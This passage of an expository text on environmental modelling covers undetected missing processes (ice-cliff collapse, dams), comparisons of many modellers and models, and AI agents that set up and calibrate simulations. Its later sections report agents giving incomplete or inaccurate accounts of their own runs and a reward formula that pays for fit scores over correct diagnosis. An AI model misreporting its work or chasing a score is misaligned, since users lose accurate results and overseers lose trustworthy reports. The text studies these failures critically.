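NASA's satellite recorded the ozone hole, but its software flagged the very low readings as suspect, which delayed their recognition. The software did not delete the readings, contrary to a popular story. In 1986 scientists published the satellite's October averages for every year from 1979 to 1985, which showed the lowest ozone values over Antarctica falling by 40%. The flag was an ordinary range check of the kind that catches wrong units, and it marked correct values as suspect because the expected range was wrong.

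### When an absent process starts to show

A conservation law fixes the total amount of a quantity, but many processes only move that quantity or change its form. Kelvin's model of a solid Earth and Perry's model of a mixed one both conserve energy exactly and differ only in how fast the heat escapes. The reaction on the cloud particles starts and ends with the same two chlorine atoms, so a chemistry model conserves chlorine whether or not it includes the reaction.

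A balance made from measurements reveals more, because nothing forces it to close. In the valley with the dam, the starting soil water and the rain total 132 mm, but the measured evaporation, river flow and remaining soil water total only 110.06 mm. The gap of 21.94 mm is exactly the water behind the dam. This check requires measuring every term, with a combined error smaller than the gap. In most catchments, the uncertainty in soil water alone is too large.

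Geophysicists have used the gap between a model's predictions and measurements to study the ocean floor. New sea floor forms at ridges and cools as it moves away, and Kelvin's formula describes most of this cooling well. But close to the ridges, the measured heat flow is lower than the formula predicts, because seawater circulating through the young rock carries heat away. Geophysicists use the shortfall to estimate how much heat the water carries, and from that, how much water flows.

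A model can fit past data well and still lack a process that had little effect in the past. Suppose a reaction destroys 2% of spring ozone, and the loss grows with the square of the chlorine level. If spring ozone already varies by 5% from year to year, nobody will notice the loss. If chlorine triples, the loss rises to 18% every spring. Averaging can also hide a process, because a 30% loss that lasts two months lowers the yearly mean by only 5%.

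A missing process therefore tends to show up when the system moves outside the recorded conditions. The forcing may grow beyond its past range, as chlorine did, or someone may look at a place or season that the model was never tested on. Sometimes a different kind of measurement reveals it, as when radioactive dating showed that rocks were far older than Kelvin's limit. The misfit then usually follows a pattern instead of scattering at random. At Halley, it grew year after year and appeared only in spring.

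### Adding the collapse of ice cliffs

Adding a suspected missing process to a model can be hard, and Antarctic ice cliffs are an example. The Antarctic ice sheet flows to the sea, where much of it floats as ice shelves. If a shelf breaks up, it can leave a cliff at the front of the ice that still rests on the ground. A tall enough cliff may collapse under its own weight and expose a taller one behind it, which may collapse in turn, so that the ice front keeps retreating inland. Glaciologists call this marine ice cliff instability.

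Robert DeConto and David Pollard included collapsing ice cliffs in a 2016 model of the whole Antarctic ice sheet. Ancient shorelines suggested that the sea had stood 6 to 9 metres higher in periods only slightly warmer than today, and the model with collapsing cliffs could match that (Quanta Magazine, 2025). In their formula, cliffs begin to fail at 80 metres above the sea and retreat by up to 10 metres a day once they exceed 100 metres. The formula rested on limited observations of two glaciers, one in Greenland and one on the Antarctic Peninsula. Under high emissions, the model projected that Antarctica would raise sea level by up to 1 metre by 2100 and by more than 15 metres by 2300. The same group later revised these figures to about 0.35 and 9 metres.

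Others doubted that the chain of failures would continue. In 2019 Fiona Clerc, then a graduate student at MIT, told MIT News that very tall cliffs would fail catastrophically only if the shelves disappeared within hours. If a shelf took days or weeks to disappear, she said, the cliff behind it would flow outwards instead of snapping. In the University of Michigan's *Collapse may not always be inevitable for marine ice cliffs* (2021), the glaciologist Jeremy Bassis compared the ice, which can thin faster than it fails, to a pancake spreading in a frying pan.

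In *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability*, Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) tested this instability with three ice-sheet models. They used a newer formula, derived from a detailed simulation of cracking ice, in which only cliffs above 135 metres fail, and taller cliffs fail faster. They removed all the floating ice in front of Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica at once, chose the fastest calving rates (calving is the loss of ice from the front), and ran the models for 100 years. In all three, the front barely moved. The cliff was taller than 135 metres in only a few places, where it calved at no more than 6 to 7 metres a day, or about 2.5 km a year. Without the floating ice, the glacier sped up by as much as 3 km a year, so new ice usually arrived faster than the cliff lost it. The stretched ice near the front also thinned by 100 to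 150 metres a year, which lowered the cliff.

The researchers then forced the glacier to retreat for 50 years into a deeper basin, where taller cliffs form, and removed the shelf again. The front retreated slightly and stopped. In further runs, calving had to be 25 times faster to start an unstoppable retreat.

Agreement among the three models is less reassuring because they all used the same calving formula. That formula allows no calving below 135 metres, which Morlighem and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic. They also stress that Thwaites may still retreat for other reasons.

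Observations have since challenged both formulas. In *Empirical constraints on ice-cliff calving* (2025), Needell, Walker and Bassis compiled 15,015 cliff heights in Antarctica and Greenland from aircraft and satellite laser measurements. The tallest was 128 metres, below the 135-metre threshold. They also measured calving rates at four glaciers with tall cliffs. Cliffs of about 100 metres calved more than three times as fast as DeConto and Pollard's formula predicts, and the newer formula gives the observed rates only for cliffs nearly twice as tall. Yet none of these glaciers went into runaway retreat.

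Both formulas make calving depend on cliff height alone, but whether a cliff grows or shrinks depends on more than that. Leaving aside snowfall and melting, the thickness H of the ice at the front changes as

dH/dt = C·s − e·H

where C is the calving rate, s is how much the ice thickens per kilometre inland, and e is the rate at which the ice stretches. Suppose a front 800 metres thick calves at 3 km a year and stretches by 10% a year. Stretching thins it by 80 metres a year. If the ice thickens inland by 20 metres per kilometre, calving exposes ice 60 metres thicker each year, so the front still gets thinner and the retreat dies out. If it thickens by 40 metres per kilometre, calving adds 120 metres a year, and the cliff grows. Needell and colleagues found that the ice behind the tallest cliffs thickened only gently, which explains why those cliffs stabilised. They warn that cliffs elsewhere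 may have steeper ice behind them.

DeConto and Pollard were therefore right that tall cliffs fail quickly, and their formula understates the speed. The evidence for a runaway is much weaker, because nobody has observed one. But observations of three glaciers with known ice thickness can't rule one out for Thwaites, whose cliffs could exceed 200 metres if its front retreats far enough inland. The match with ancient sea levels isn't conclusive either, since any other missing process that speeds up ice loss in a warm climate could produce the same match.

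One candidate is seawater that pushes under the edge of the grounded ice. Most models treat the place where the ice begins to float as a sharp line. NASA JPL's *NASA Study Refines Projections for Thwaites Glacier* (2026) describes a model in which tides carry warm water several miles beneath the ice and melt it from below. The model matched satellite records of the glacier's retreat since the 1990s four times as closely as models without the process. According to UC Irvine (2026), it projects up to 30 millimetres of sea-level rise from Thwaites by 2100, twice earlier estimates, even with no further warming. The evidence for this process is stronger than the evidence for runaway cliffs because the model was tested against the observed retreat of Thwaites itself. Even so, a new process can improve a fit by compensating for errors elsewhere in the model, as soil did for the missing dams.

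Leaving ice-cliff collapse out of a model assumes that it has no effect, but including it means choosing a rate that the evidence barely constrains. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC left runaway cliff collapse out of its main projections and presented it in a separate scenario, which it called unlikely but high-impact. Sea level rises twice as much by 2100 in that scenario as in the other projections. Presenting it separately lets coastal planners see how much of the extra rise depends on a process that may not happen.

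## Choosing between defensible assumptions

Competent glaciologists can defend either including ice-cliff collapse in a projection or leaving it out. Every process-based model rests on many such choices, most of them much less well known. One way to find out how much these choices matter is to give several modellers the same problem without telling them the answer, then compare their results.

### Ten forecasts for one small catchment

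In 2005 Vattenfall Europe Mining built an artificial catchment, known as Chicken Creek, in a mining area in north-eastern Germany. The company spread 2 to 3 metres of sand over a nearly watertight layer of clay, on a gentle 6-hectare slope that drains into a small lake. *Comparative predictions of discharge from an artificial catchment (Chicken Creek)* (Holländer, Blume and colleagues, 2009) describes how ten modellers, each using a different model, predicted the catchment's outflow over three years. The modellers received hourly weather data, the heights of the sand and clay surfaces, the soil texture, the plant cover, the first groundwater levels and an aerial photograph. The organisers withheld the flow measurements, so the modellers could not calibrate their models, and none of them had seen the site.

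The table gives the results for the second year, when 565 mm of rain fell. Conductivity is the speed at which water moves through saturated soil.

| Model | Soil conductivity assumed (mm per hour) | Evaporation (mm) | Flow into the lake (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-Vi | 90 | 156 | 346 |
| SIMULAT | 61 | 318 | 339 |
| Catflow | 146 | 170 | 262 |
| NetThales | 50 | 284 | 259 |
| CMF | 417 | 104 | 238 |
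| Topmodel | 58 | 384 | 171 |
| WaSiM-ETH | 118 | 371 | 162 |
| SWAT | 75 | 409 | 145 |
| CoupModel | 84 | 563 | 27 |
| HYDRUS-2D (six scenarios) | 54 | 520–579 | 19–67 |
| Observed | – | 165 (estimate) | 105 |

The highest flow is 18 times the lowest. No single parameter explains the differences, since NetThales, HYDRUS-2D and Topmodel used almost the same conductivity but gave very different flows. Some of the spread is numerical error. SIMULAT's evaporation and flow add up to 92 mm more than the rain, while its stored water fell by only 9 mm, so that run fails an ordinary water balance check.

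The observed flow comes from measurements at the lake, but evaporation is estimated, and the estimate is probably too low. Subtracting evaporation, flow and the rise in groundwater from the rain leaves 226 mm unexplained, or 40% of the rain. The claim that most models overestimated evaporation is therefore weaker than the claim that most overestimated flow.

Many of the choices behind these numbers came from experience elsewhere. The NetThales modeller first assumed a root zone 5 cm deep, and 70% of the rain reached the lake in the model. That seemed too high compared with other German and Austrian catchments, so the modeller deepened the root zone to 30 cm, which gave about 50%. The real figure that year was 19%. The CoupModel modeller took soil properties from Swedish sands. The SWAT modeller kept the software's defaults, which are also somebody's choices, to influence the result as little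 as possible.

The modellers also shared some mistakes. Coarse sand should absorb rain faster than the heaviest storm delivers it, so most of the models sent nearly all the rain underground. But a crust formed on the bare surface within a year, and much of the rain ran off and cut gullies, visible in the photograph. Most modellers also started with wet soil, as they would in an old catchment, but the company had laid the sand dry.

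One modeller began some HYDRUS-2D runs with dry soil, but too little water reached the lake to fill it in the first year. The modeller knew that the lake existed and rejected those runs. Dry soil was the correct assumption, but HYDRUS-2D cannot simulate surface runoff, so the model needed wet soil to supply the water that had really run off the surface.

### What a site visit changed

The modellers then met, compared their assumptions and visited the catchment. *Impact of modellers' decisions on hydrological a priori predictions* (Holländer, Bormann and colleagues, 2014) reports two further rounds of forecasts. The modellers received no new data for the second round, but the standard deviation of their evaporation figures fell by a third to a half. Their forecasts of second-year flow now ranged from 99 to 327 mm.

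For the third round, the organisers offered extra measurements at a notional price. The modelled flows still ranged from 47 to 291 mm, and modellers who spent more did not improve more. Visiting the site and talking with colleagues seem to have helped more than the data, although some cheap measurements, such as infiltration tests, were useful.

After the visit, everyone accepted that a crust mattered, but the conductivity values modellers chose for it ranged from 0.06 to 20 mm per hour. Even their rainfall totals differed, because some corrected the gauge readings for losses. For the same year, one used 716 mm and others used 565 mm.

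Holländer and colleagues conclude that the modeller's judgement matters as much as the model. Their experiment can't quite establish this, because each modeller used a different model, so the two effects can't be separated. They also call their results qualitative, since they had only ten modellers and one unusual catchment. *Subjective modeling decisions can significantly impact the simulation of flood and drought events*, a study of the Thur basin in Switzerland, provides better evidence. The researchers looked beyond the choice of model and varied four set-up decisions that a user may make quickly and never report: the model's spatial resolution, the spatial detail of the weather data, the calibration period and the measure of fit. The measure of fit mainly affected the simulated flood, and the calibration period mainly affected the simulated drought.

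### Thirty-six river models and twenty-seven wheat models

If one team runs all the models in the same way, the remaining differences come from the models. Knoben, Freer and colleagues (2020) did this for tank-type models, relatives of the one-store model, in *A brief analysis of conceptual model structure uncertainty*. Their published data set covers 36 model structures in 559 American catchments with little human influence. They calibrated every structure in every catchment against three measures of fit, for a total of 60,372 calibrations.

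Uncertainty about the right structure was high across catchments and measures of fit. Some structures suited certain measures better, so the best model for floods need not be the best for low flows. Knoben and colleagues also found no sign that models with up to 15 calibrated parameters systematically overfitted, that is, fitted quirks of the calibration data and then failed on new data. A modeller therefore can't rule out a candidate just because it is more complicated.

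The team found no clear link between how well a model did in a catchment and the catchment's geology, topography, soil or vegetation. Success depended more on the pattern of the river's flow, which a modeller can use only if there is a flow record. Choosing a model from a map of the landscape may therefore work little better than using the institute's usual one.

Crop models that reproduce past yields can still disagree about yields in a different climate. *Uncertainty in simulating wheat yields under climate change* (Asseng, Ewert and colleagues, 2013) compared 27 wheat models at sites in the Netherlands, Argentina, India and Australia. With enough information about a site, individual models reproduced its measured yields accurately. The same models disagreed about how yields would change in a warmer climate with more carbon dioxide, and the disagreement grew with the size of the change.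 The choice of crop model contributed more to the uncertainty than the choice of climate model. Four sites are few for a crop grown across the world, but we would expect this pattern from equifinality, because past yields cannot distinguish between models whose formulas for heat and carbon dioxide differ mainly outside the past range.

Someone who runs only one model sees none of this disagreement. In *Socio-environmental modeling shows physics-like confidence*, Puy, Bacon and colleagues (2025) examined 2,942 papers that use water models. A third of them mentioned uncertainty or sensitivity in the title, abstract or keywords, and about 30% of that third included a technical sensitivity analysis, which measures how far the output moves when the inputs change. Puy and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the papers may report results without a stringent sensitivity analysis. The true share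 may be lower, because their search would miss any analysis that the abstract left out. The median analysis varied seven inputs, which is few for global water models with 30 or 44 parameters.

### A choice that nobody made

The Chicken Creek modellers could explain their choices when asked, but software also makes choices that its users never consider. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case involving JutulGPT, an AI agent from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. JutulGPT uses the language model GPT-5.2 to write, run and repair scripts for JutulDarcy, a simulator of fluid flow through porous rock, and logs the assumptions it makes.

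The user asked for a model of a dome-shaped oil reservoir in which water from four wells pushes oil towards three others over ten years. Before writing any code, the agent asked about the rock's porosity, the fluids' viscosities, the starting conditions and the positions of the wells, and proposed a value for each, with a reason. The finished model had 300,000 cells and ran to the end.

The researchers then had the agent describe its model in three ways: as detailed instructions for rebuilding it exactly, as a technical report with equations, and as a short paragraph like those in journal articles. They gave each description to a fresh agent that could not see the original code or output. Each produced a simulation that ran and looked plausible. JutulDarcy completes a run only if the errors in mass are below a tolerance and the solver has converged, so all three simulations also passed its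 internal checks.

Two of them behaved differently from the original because of how they treated density. A common formula for a fluid's density ρ at pressure p is

ρ = ρ_ref · exp(c · (p − p_ref))

where ρ_ref is the density at a reference pressure p_ref and c is the compressibility. The original used densities of 1,000 kg per cubic metre for water and 800 for oil at the surface, where the pressure is 1 bar, but the reservoir was at about 89 bar. If c is zero, the difference of 200 stays the same at depth. Suppose instead that oil gets 0.1% denser with each bar and water 0.005%. At 89 bar the oil weighs 874 kg and the water 1,004 kg, and the difference shrinks to about 131. (These two compressibilities are only an illustration.) A smaller difference means that water sinks through the oil less readily. In the original run, water and oil formed a patchy mixture. In the rebuilt model with zero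 compressibility, the water sank quickly and ran along the most permeable layer at the bottom.

JutulGPT's simulation used compressible fluids because that was the default in the function it called to set up the densities. The log listed only the agent's decisions, so this assumption was missing from it. It was also missing from the technical report written from the same session. The agent that received the report had to choose for itself and set the compressibility c to zero.

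In *Talking to your simulator*, an article on SINTEF's website, Lie, Torben and colleagues (2026) explain that the agent given the journal-style paragraph also set compressibility to zero, while the one given detailed instructions built a compressible model. They attribute the difference to chance because none of the descriptions mentioned compressibility. The detailed instructions didn't, but the journal-style paragraph states that the two fluids have constant densities, so the agent that received it was following its instructions. The paragraph was wrong about the original model, which was compressible by default. The agent that built that model had apparently assumed the opposite when it described its own work.

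The journal-style rebuild also had a symmetrical pattern of producing wells and a differently shaped dome. The dome's shape changed the pore volume and therefore the amount of water injected. Each description went to only one agent, so the experiment doesn't show how often such differences arise.

Both treatments of density are defensible. Engineers use incompressible models when pressure changes little and compressible ones when it changes enough to matter. Someone who knew about the choice could settle it with data on the oil and fix the script by changing two lines. The hard part is noticing the choice, because setting c to zero leaves a visible line in the script and accepting the default does not.

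Lie and colleagues suggest that an agent should keep a checklist of everything a simulation leaves to defaults, and either log each item or ask the user to confirm it. A complete list could be very long because some models have many numbers written into their code. JutulDarcy can compute how strongly its output depends on almost any number in the model, so an agent could rank the numerical defaults and ask only about those that affect the output most. To find out how much a choice between two formulas matters, the agent would still have to run the model with each.

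Better language models won't necessarily fix this. Lie and colleagues expect them to make fewer explicit mistakes but "not automatically make fewer tacit ones". An agent can question a default only if it knows the default exists, and that depends partly on whether the simulator reports it.

### Eighteen teams and a detailed specification

Human experts leave similar gaps. The Society of Petroleum Engineers runs comparison projects in which many groups simulate the same problem. The eleventh, SPE11, was about storing carbon dioxide underground. Its organisers, who included some of the JutulGPT researchers, wrote an unusually detailed description and supplied input files so that every team would solve the same equations for the same rock.

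The results from the 18 SPE11 teams still varied substantially. Unlike the Chicken Creek modellers, these teams were not working with sparse data or unfamiliar terrain. According to Lie and colleagues, undocumented factors strongly influenced the variation, and unreported choices in setting up the runs mattered at least as much as the computational choices that teams did report. Comparing the teams' written methods would therefore leave much of the variation unexplained. The script, its inputs and the exact software version are more useful for reproducing a result than even the best description.

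### What agreement among models shows

Whether agreement between several models is good evidence depends on what the models have in common. The one-store catchment shows why. The table gives its outflow in millimetres per day for three drainage formulas, all of which release 10 mm a day from a store of 100 mm. The storm and the evaporation are the same as before.

| Day | Q = 0.1·S | Q = 0.001·S² | Q = 0.2·(S − 50) | River below the dam |
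|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 14.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.8 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 8.3 | 8.2 | 5.0 |

In all three models, the flow rises on day two and falls afterwards, so the rise does not depend on which of these formulas describes the soil. The agreement is not evidence about the dam's effect, because none of the models includes the dam. They give flows of 12.0 to 14.4 mm on day two, far above the river's 5 mm.

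Philosophers call this kind of reasoning robustness analysis. The biologist Richard Levins summarized it in 1966 as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every model is false in some way, but if models with different falsehoods give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on those falsehoods. The difficulty is establishing that the models are independent.

In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker considered whether agreement among climate models shows that a prediction is likely to be true, should significantly raise confidence in it, or makes the evidence for it more secure. Each inference holds under certain conditions. The first, for example, requires good reason to think that at least one model in the set is right about the prediction. Parker concluded that the climate ensembles of the time did not meet these conditions,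 because they contained the models that research groups happened to have built rather than a set chosen to cover the plausible alternatives.

Agreement among models is weaker evidence when they share errors. Suppose a hydrologist thinks a river's summer flow is equally likely to fall or not fall. Suppose also that a typical model projects a fall 80% of the time if the flow will fall, and 40% of the time if it won't. One projection of a fall doubles the odds, raising the probability from 50% to 67%. Twelve such projections from models with unrelated errors multiply the odds by 2¹², or 4,096, and raise the probability to 99.98%. If the twelve models are near-copies that always give the same answer, the probability is still 67%. If they belong to three unrelated families, and models within each family always agree, it is 89%. Many climate models descend from the same code, so treating their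 projections as independent can greatly overstate the evidence.

Shared errors also limit what averaging can do. If the errors of n models all have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation r, the variance of the error in their average is

σ² · (r + (1 − r)/n)

If twelve models each have error variance σ² and the correlation between any two models' errors is r = 0.5, the variance of their mean error is 0.54σ², about what two independent models would give. Adding a hundred more models would barely reduce it, because the shared part, rσ², never averages out.

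Both effects appeared at Chicken Creek. By the third round, the average of the models' predictions was 24.2 cubic metres a day, close to the measured 21.8 (excluding the first months and one snowmelt flood), and Holländer and colleagues recommend ensembles. But the average was too high on quiet days and far too low during storms, when it fell to about two-fifths of the real flow at worst. Errors in opposite directions cancelled in the total, but the models' shared tendency to send storm water underground still distorted the daily predictions. The average could therefore serve a reservoir manager who needs the yearly total, but not an engineer designing a culvert to carry storm flow.

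### When agreement does count

The philosopher Jonah Schupbach answered the doubts about independence in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018). He argued that models need not be independent in every respect, as long as a further model can rule out a particular rival explanation for the result. For example, someone might suspect that the rise on day two is a by-product of the formula Q = 0.1·S. If it were, the rise would probably have disappeared under a different drainage formula. It did not, so the suspicion is weaker, even though both models treat evaporation identically. Testing a suspicion about dams would require a model that includes a dam.

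This seems to me the more useful way to look at an ensemble, provided someone states the rival explanation first. It also explains why agreement among the same models can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. Climate models with very different cloud formulas all produce warming when carbon dioxide rises, so the warming is not a by-product of one cloud formula. They differ widely in how much warming they produce, and clouds are a main reason. Schupbach's argument doesn't help when the models agree on a result that depends on an assumption they all share, which is the case that worried Parker.

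### Why the IPCC widens the range

The IPCC has long treated the uncertainty in climate projections as wider than the spread of the models. For its 2013 report, the models that ran the highest emissions scenario projected 2.6 to 4.8 °C of warming (5th to 95th percentile) by 2081–2100, compared with 1986–2005. Treating the models as a fair sample would give that range a 90% probability, but the IPCC called it "likely", its term for a probability of at least 66%.

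In a normal distribution, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, and 66% lies within 0.954. If the range has a probability of only 66%, the real standard deviation is 1.645/0.954 = 1.72 times the one implied by the models' spread. The 90% range would then be about 1.8 to 5.6 °C. Since "likely" means at least 66%, this is the widest reading of the IPCC's statement.

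The 66% comes from expert judgement, not a formula. The experts know that the models share code, leave out some of the same processes and were tuned to the same observations. The adjustment's weakness is that it widens the range without moving its centre. If the shared error is in one direction, as it was at Chicken Creek, the centre is wrong too.

In its 2021 report, the IPCC combined model projections of global temperature with observed warming and separate estimates of how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide, because several of the newest models warmed faster than the observed record supports. Unlike widening a range, using evidence from outside the ensemble can shift its centre.

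### Twelve models in one session

International projects to compare crop and climate-impact models needed dozens of teams and years of work to align their inputs and outputs. Li and colleagues, whose knowledge packages appeared in earlier sections, showed that an AI agent can now make a small comparison in a single session. Given a request in ordinary language, their agent assembled twelve runoff models from six modelling families for the Yangtze River at Yichang, aligned the simulated flows and calculated their spread.

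This removes the best excuse for using only one model. If twelve models give answers that differ by a factor of three, the user learns how much the result depends on the choice of model, which no single run could reveal. If the answers are close, the user still has to check which assumptions differ between the models. Yichang is a short distance downstream of the Three Gorges Dam, and twelve models without reservoirs could give nearly the same flow there even though the dam's operators have since changed it.

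An ensemble run by one agent also differs from one run by twelve teams. The agent probably prepares the weather, soil and terrain data for all the models from the same sources, so an error there affects every member. Using common inputs makes it easier to trace differences to the models, as in the study of 559 catchments. But it leaves out the variation between modellers, which was large at Chicken Creek and in SPE11, and the spread will probably be too narrow as a result. An agent could restore some of that variation by repeating each model with other defensible inputs and defaults. (Varying the parameters within one model is a different exercise, which a later section covers.)

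Disagreement between models can also expose operational errors. In another demonstration by Li and colleagues, an official in north-eastern China wanted to check a farming cooperative's claim to have cut its emissions of nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas, by 30%. The agent ran three models, whose results differed by 55 percentage points. It found two configuration errors, adjusted the parameters to the local soil and concluded that the ensemble did not support the claim. It proposed a cut of 10 to 15% instead.

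Running three models was useful because it exposed the two errors. The narrower range deserves more caution, since an agent that looks for faults only when models disagree will tend to produce agreement. The corrections count as evidence only if there is a reason for them besides the disagreement, such as a wrong unit or a measured soil property. The agent should also check the models near the middle as carefully as the outliers.

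Runs that take little compute are most useful when the ensemble members are chosen to differ in the assumption that is in doubt. In the upper Mekong study, two versions of VIC, one with reservoirs and one without, were enough to show that the projections depended on the dams. An agent could run the same pair at Yichang in the session in which it now produces twelve models.

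## How an executing agent passes over a structural error

An executing agent is an AI system that sets up, runs, checks and reports a simulation by itself. It can run a river model with and without reservoirs in one session, but will do so only if something makes it suspect that reservoirs matter. It relies on signals such as error messages, plausibility checks and fit scores. Some structural errors change none of these signals, so even a careful agent needs information from outside the run to notice them. Other errors leave a visible misfit, but agents sometimes deliver the result anyway.

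### From request to report

Suppose a water authority asks an agent for the daily flow of the Huai River at Bengbu, which has reservoirs upstream. The agent uses a version of VIC that does not simulate reservoirs. The table lists what the agent sees at each step.

| Step | Signals the agent receives | Structural errors that would change them |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a model | The request, the model's documentation, earlier studies | An omission that the documentation states |
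| Prepare inputs | File formats, units, value ranges, maps of terrain, soil and land cover | A missing process that shows up on a map, such as a large reservoir |
| Run | Exit code, error messages, solver convergence | Equations that the solver cannot handle |
| Check | Water balance, ranges of the output | An error large enough to make the output implausible |
| Calibrate | Fit score, size and timing of the misses | An error that the adjustable parameters cannot absorb |
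| Report | The agent's own log, scores and figures | Only an error that the agent noted at an earlier step |

An agent is likely to find an omission stated in writing only at the first step. VIC's documentation states that water enters a grid cell only from the atmosphere, and an agent that compared this with a map of dams and canals could raise the problem before the first run. But the user has often already chosen the model.

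An agent that builds a model from a publication can reproduce a gap in the published description. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 simulate how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used as fusion fuel, escapes from a heated ceramic. Neutron damage creates defects that trap tritium, and heat repairs the defects and releases the tritium. The published model was ambiguous about the repair, and the agent left out the term for it. As a result, the simulation kept too much tritium in the ceramic and responded wrongly to the repair of the defects. Human review and further testing found the omission, which automated checks had missed.

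The next three steps mostly test for operational errors. When an automatically built model package from Li and colleagues failed its trial, an agent ran five diagnostic checks: water balance, weather data ranges, output units, parameter consistency and compatibility of settings. A model that leaves out a reservoir passes all five. The land-cover map might show a large reservoir as open water, but the run would finish in the same way.

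An agent that calibrates a model sees the misfit, but it may be able to respond only by changing parameters. In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues, 2026), a language model calibrated a simulation of anal cancer. After each run the agent saw the errors by age group and returned ten new parameter values with a written reason. It needed 16 runs, against 110 for a specialised optimiser, and had a lower error. The agent could write in its reason that an equation looked wrong, but the calibration program acted only on the ten numbers. Each number was the chance that a precancerous growth regresses in one five-year age group, and the target was the cancer rate by age. If the model lacked a process that raises the rate among 60-year-olds, changing one of those numbers could make up for it. In one version the researchers drew on clinical knowledge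 and required that the chance of regression never rise with age, which limits such compensation.

The report can contain only what the agent knows about its own run, which is why JutulGPT's report left out the compressibility default.

### Six soil parameters at Bengbu

Li and colleagues tested the calibration step at heavily altered Bengbu, where VIC's default settings had given an NSE of only 0.148. Six AI models each made ten attempts, of up to 50 rounds, to reach an NSE of 0.7 for 1980 to 1990. They could change six parameters. One sets how unevenly the ground absorbs rain, three control how the bottom soil layer drains into the river, and two are the depths of soil layers.

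| AI model | Attempts that reached 0.7 | Mean NSE | Best NSE | Mean rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 of 10 | 0.706 | 0.729 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 10 of 10 | 0.703 | 0.707 | 21.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 7 of 10 | 0.697 | 0.719 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 10 | 0.697 | 0.716 | 40.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 of 10 | 0.675 | 0.704 | 34.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 of 10 | 0.602 | 0.708 | 3.9 |

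Raising the NSE from 0.148 to 0.706 removes about 65% of the squared error. The two models that always succeeded finished just above the target on average, probably because they stopped once they reached it. Kimi usually gave up after about four rounds.

The calibrated parameters may be better values for the soil, or they may be compensating for dams that the model lacks. The input data cover weather, soil, land cover, terrain and river flow but include no list of dams, so they cannot show which explanation is right. In the upper Mekong study by Dang and colleagues, VIC's soil parameters compensated for missing reservoirs, and the six parameters at Bengbu control the same processes, from infiltration to baseflow. Part of the gain at Bengbu may therefore come from soil parameters that compensate for missing dams. Li and colleagues did not run a version with reservoirs, so this is an inference.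 One of their results also complicates it. With default settings, VIC scored 0.702 at Wangjiaba, which has reservoirs upstream too, so the default soil values may simply suit the rest of the Bengbu catchment badly.

The distinction matters when another model uses the output. In a demonstration near Bengbu, an agent passed VIC's runoff to a flood model and the flooding to a maize model, to estimate how summer floods affect the harvest. Suppose the agent had calibrated VIC so that its soil parameters compensated for dams missing from the model. The flow at the Bengbu gauge could be right while the runoff from individual grid cells, which the flood model depends on, was wrong.

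### An agent trained on the score

Developers can also train an agent to pursue a fit score. *HydroAgent* describes how researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning, a method that makes behaviour more common when it earns a reward. The task was to calibrate CREST, a river model that the US National Weather Service uses to forecast flash floods, by setting 13 parameters. At the end of an attempt, the reward was

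reward = NSE + 0.5 (if the NSE beats the target) + 0.02 × evaluations + 0.10 × (improvements − 1)

where the NSE is the best of the attempt, limited to between −1 and 1, and an improvement is an evaluation that beats the best score so far. An agent that never produced a score lost a point, and there were smaller rewards along the way. Suppose the target is 0.80. An agent that reaches 0.82 after ten evaluations, five of them improvements, earns 0.82 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 1.92. Another agent evaluates the model once, scores 0.40, and reports that the basin has a dam that CREST lacks. It earns 0.42. The formula contains nothing for a correct diagnosis of the model's structure.

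Besides the NSE, the agent's feedback included the size and timing of flood peaks and the total volume of water. But the paper connects each pattern of errors with parameters to adjust. For example, it attributes a modelled peak that is too low, with the right total volume, to how fast water moves through the channels. If the model left out a dam that stores floodwater, its peaks would be too high while the total stayed about right. By the same reasoning, an agent would slow the modelled river instead of suspecting a dam.

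Training raised the NSE at all four test gauges, for instance from 0.34 to 0.65 at one and from −0.15 to 0.40 at another. At a third gauge the NSE rose only from 0.65 to 0.68, while the error in the size of the flood peak more than doubled, which is a bad trade-off for a flash-flood model. *HydroAgent* acknowledges that single large events can dominate the NSE, and warns that badly calibrated parameters could trigger false flood warnings or suppress real ones. It recommends keeping a hydrologist involved.

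They also compared nine leading AI models, untrained for this task, with an experienced hydrologist who used a statistical search program. At one gauge the hydrologist reached an NSE of 0.85. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest with 0.754, while GPT-5.4 stopped after one of its 20 rounds with −0.159. Only Claude Opus 4.7 matched the hydrologist at any of the four gauges, and it did so at just one. Even the strongest models sometimes described a misfit correctly and then changed the wrong parameter. For example, they identified a poor fit to the river's recession after a storm but adjusted the channels, although the soil controls the recession.

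Weak calibration makes structural errors harder to recognise. A misfit that remains after a thorough search suggests that the equations are wrong, but one that remains after a single round is weak evidence. The hydrologist reached 0.85 at that gauge, so most of GPT-5.4's misfit there came from poor parameter values. An agent that stops early cannot know this and could wrongly blame the model's structure, just as another agent wrongly trusts it.

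### A motor that creates energy

In those studies the agents could change only the parameters. Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, let agents choose the structure as well. Their October study used sixteen language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent received a short description of a device, recordings of its behaviour and the noise level of the sensors. It had to build a model in Modelica, a language for assembling models from components such as springs and resistors, fit the parameters, and deliver the model with a report. Four of the five devices were simulations, so the researchers knew the right answer, and the fifth was a real switching magnet.

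For the simulated devices, the researchers compared the size of a model's typical miss with the sensor noise:

r = (root-mean-square error) / (standard deviation of the noise)

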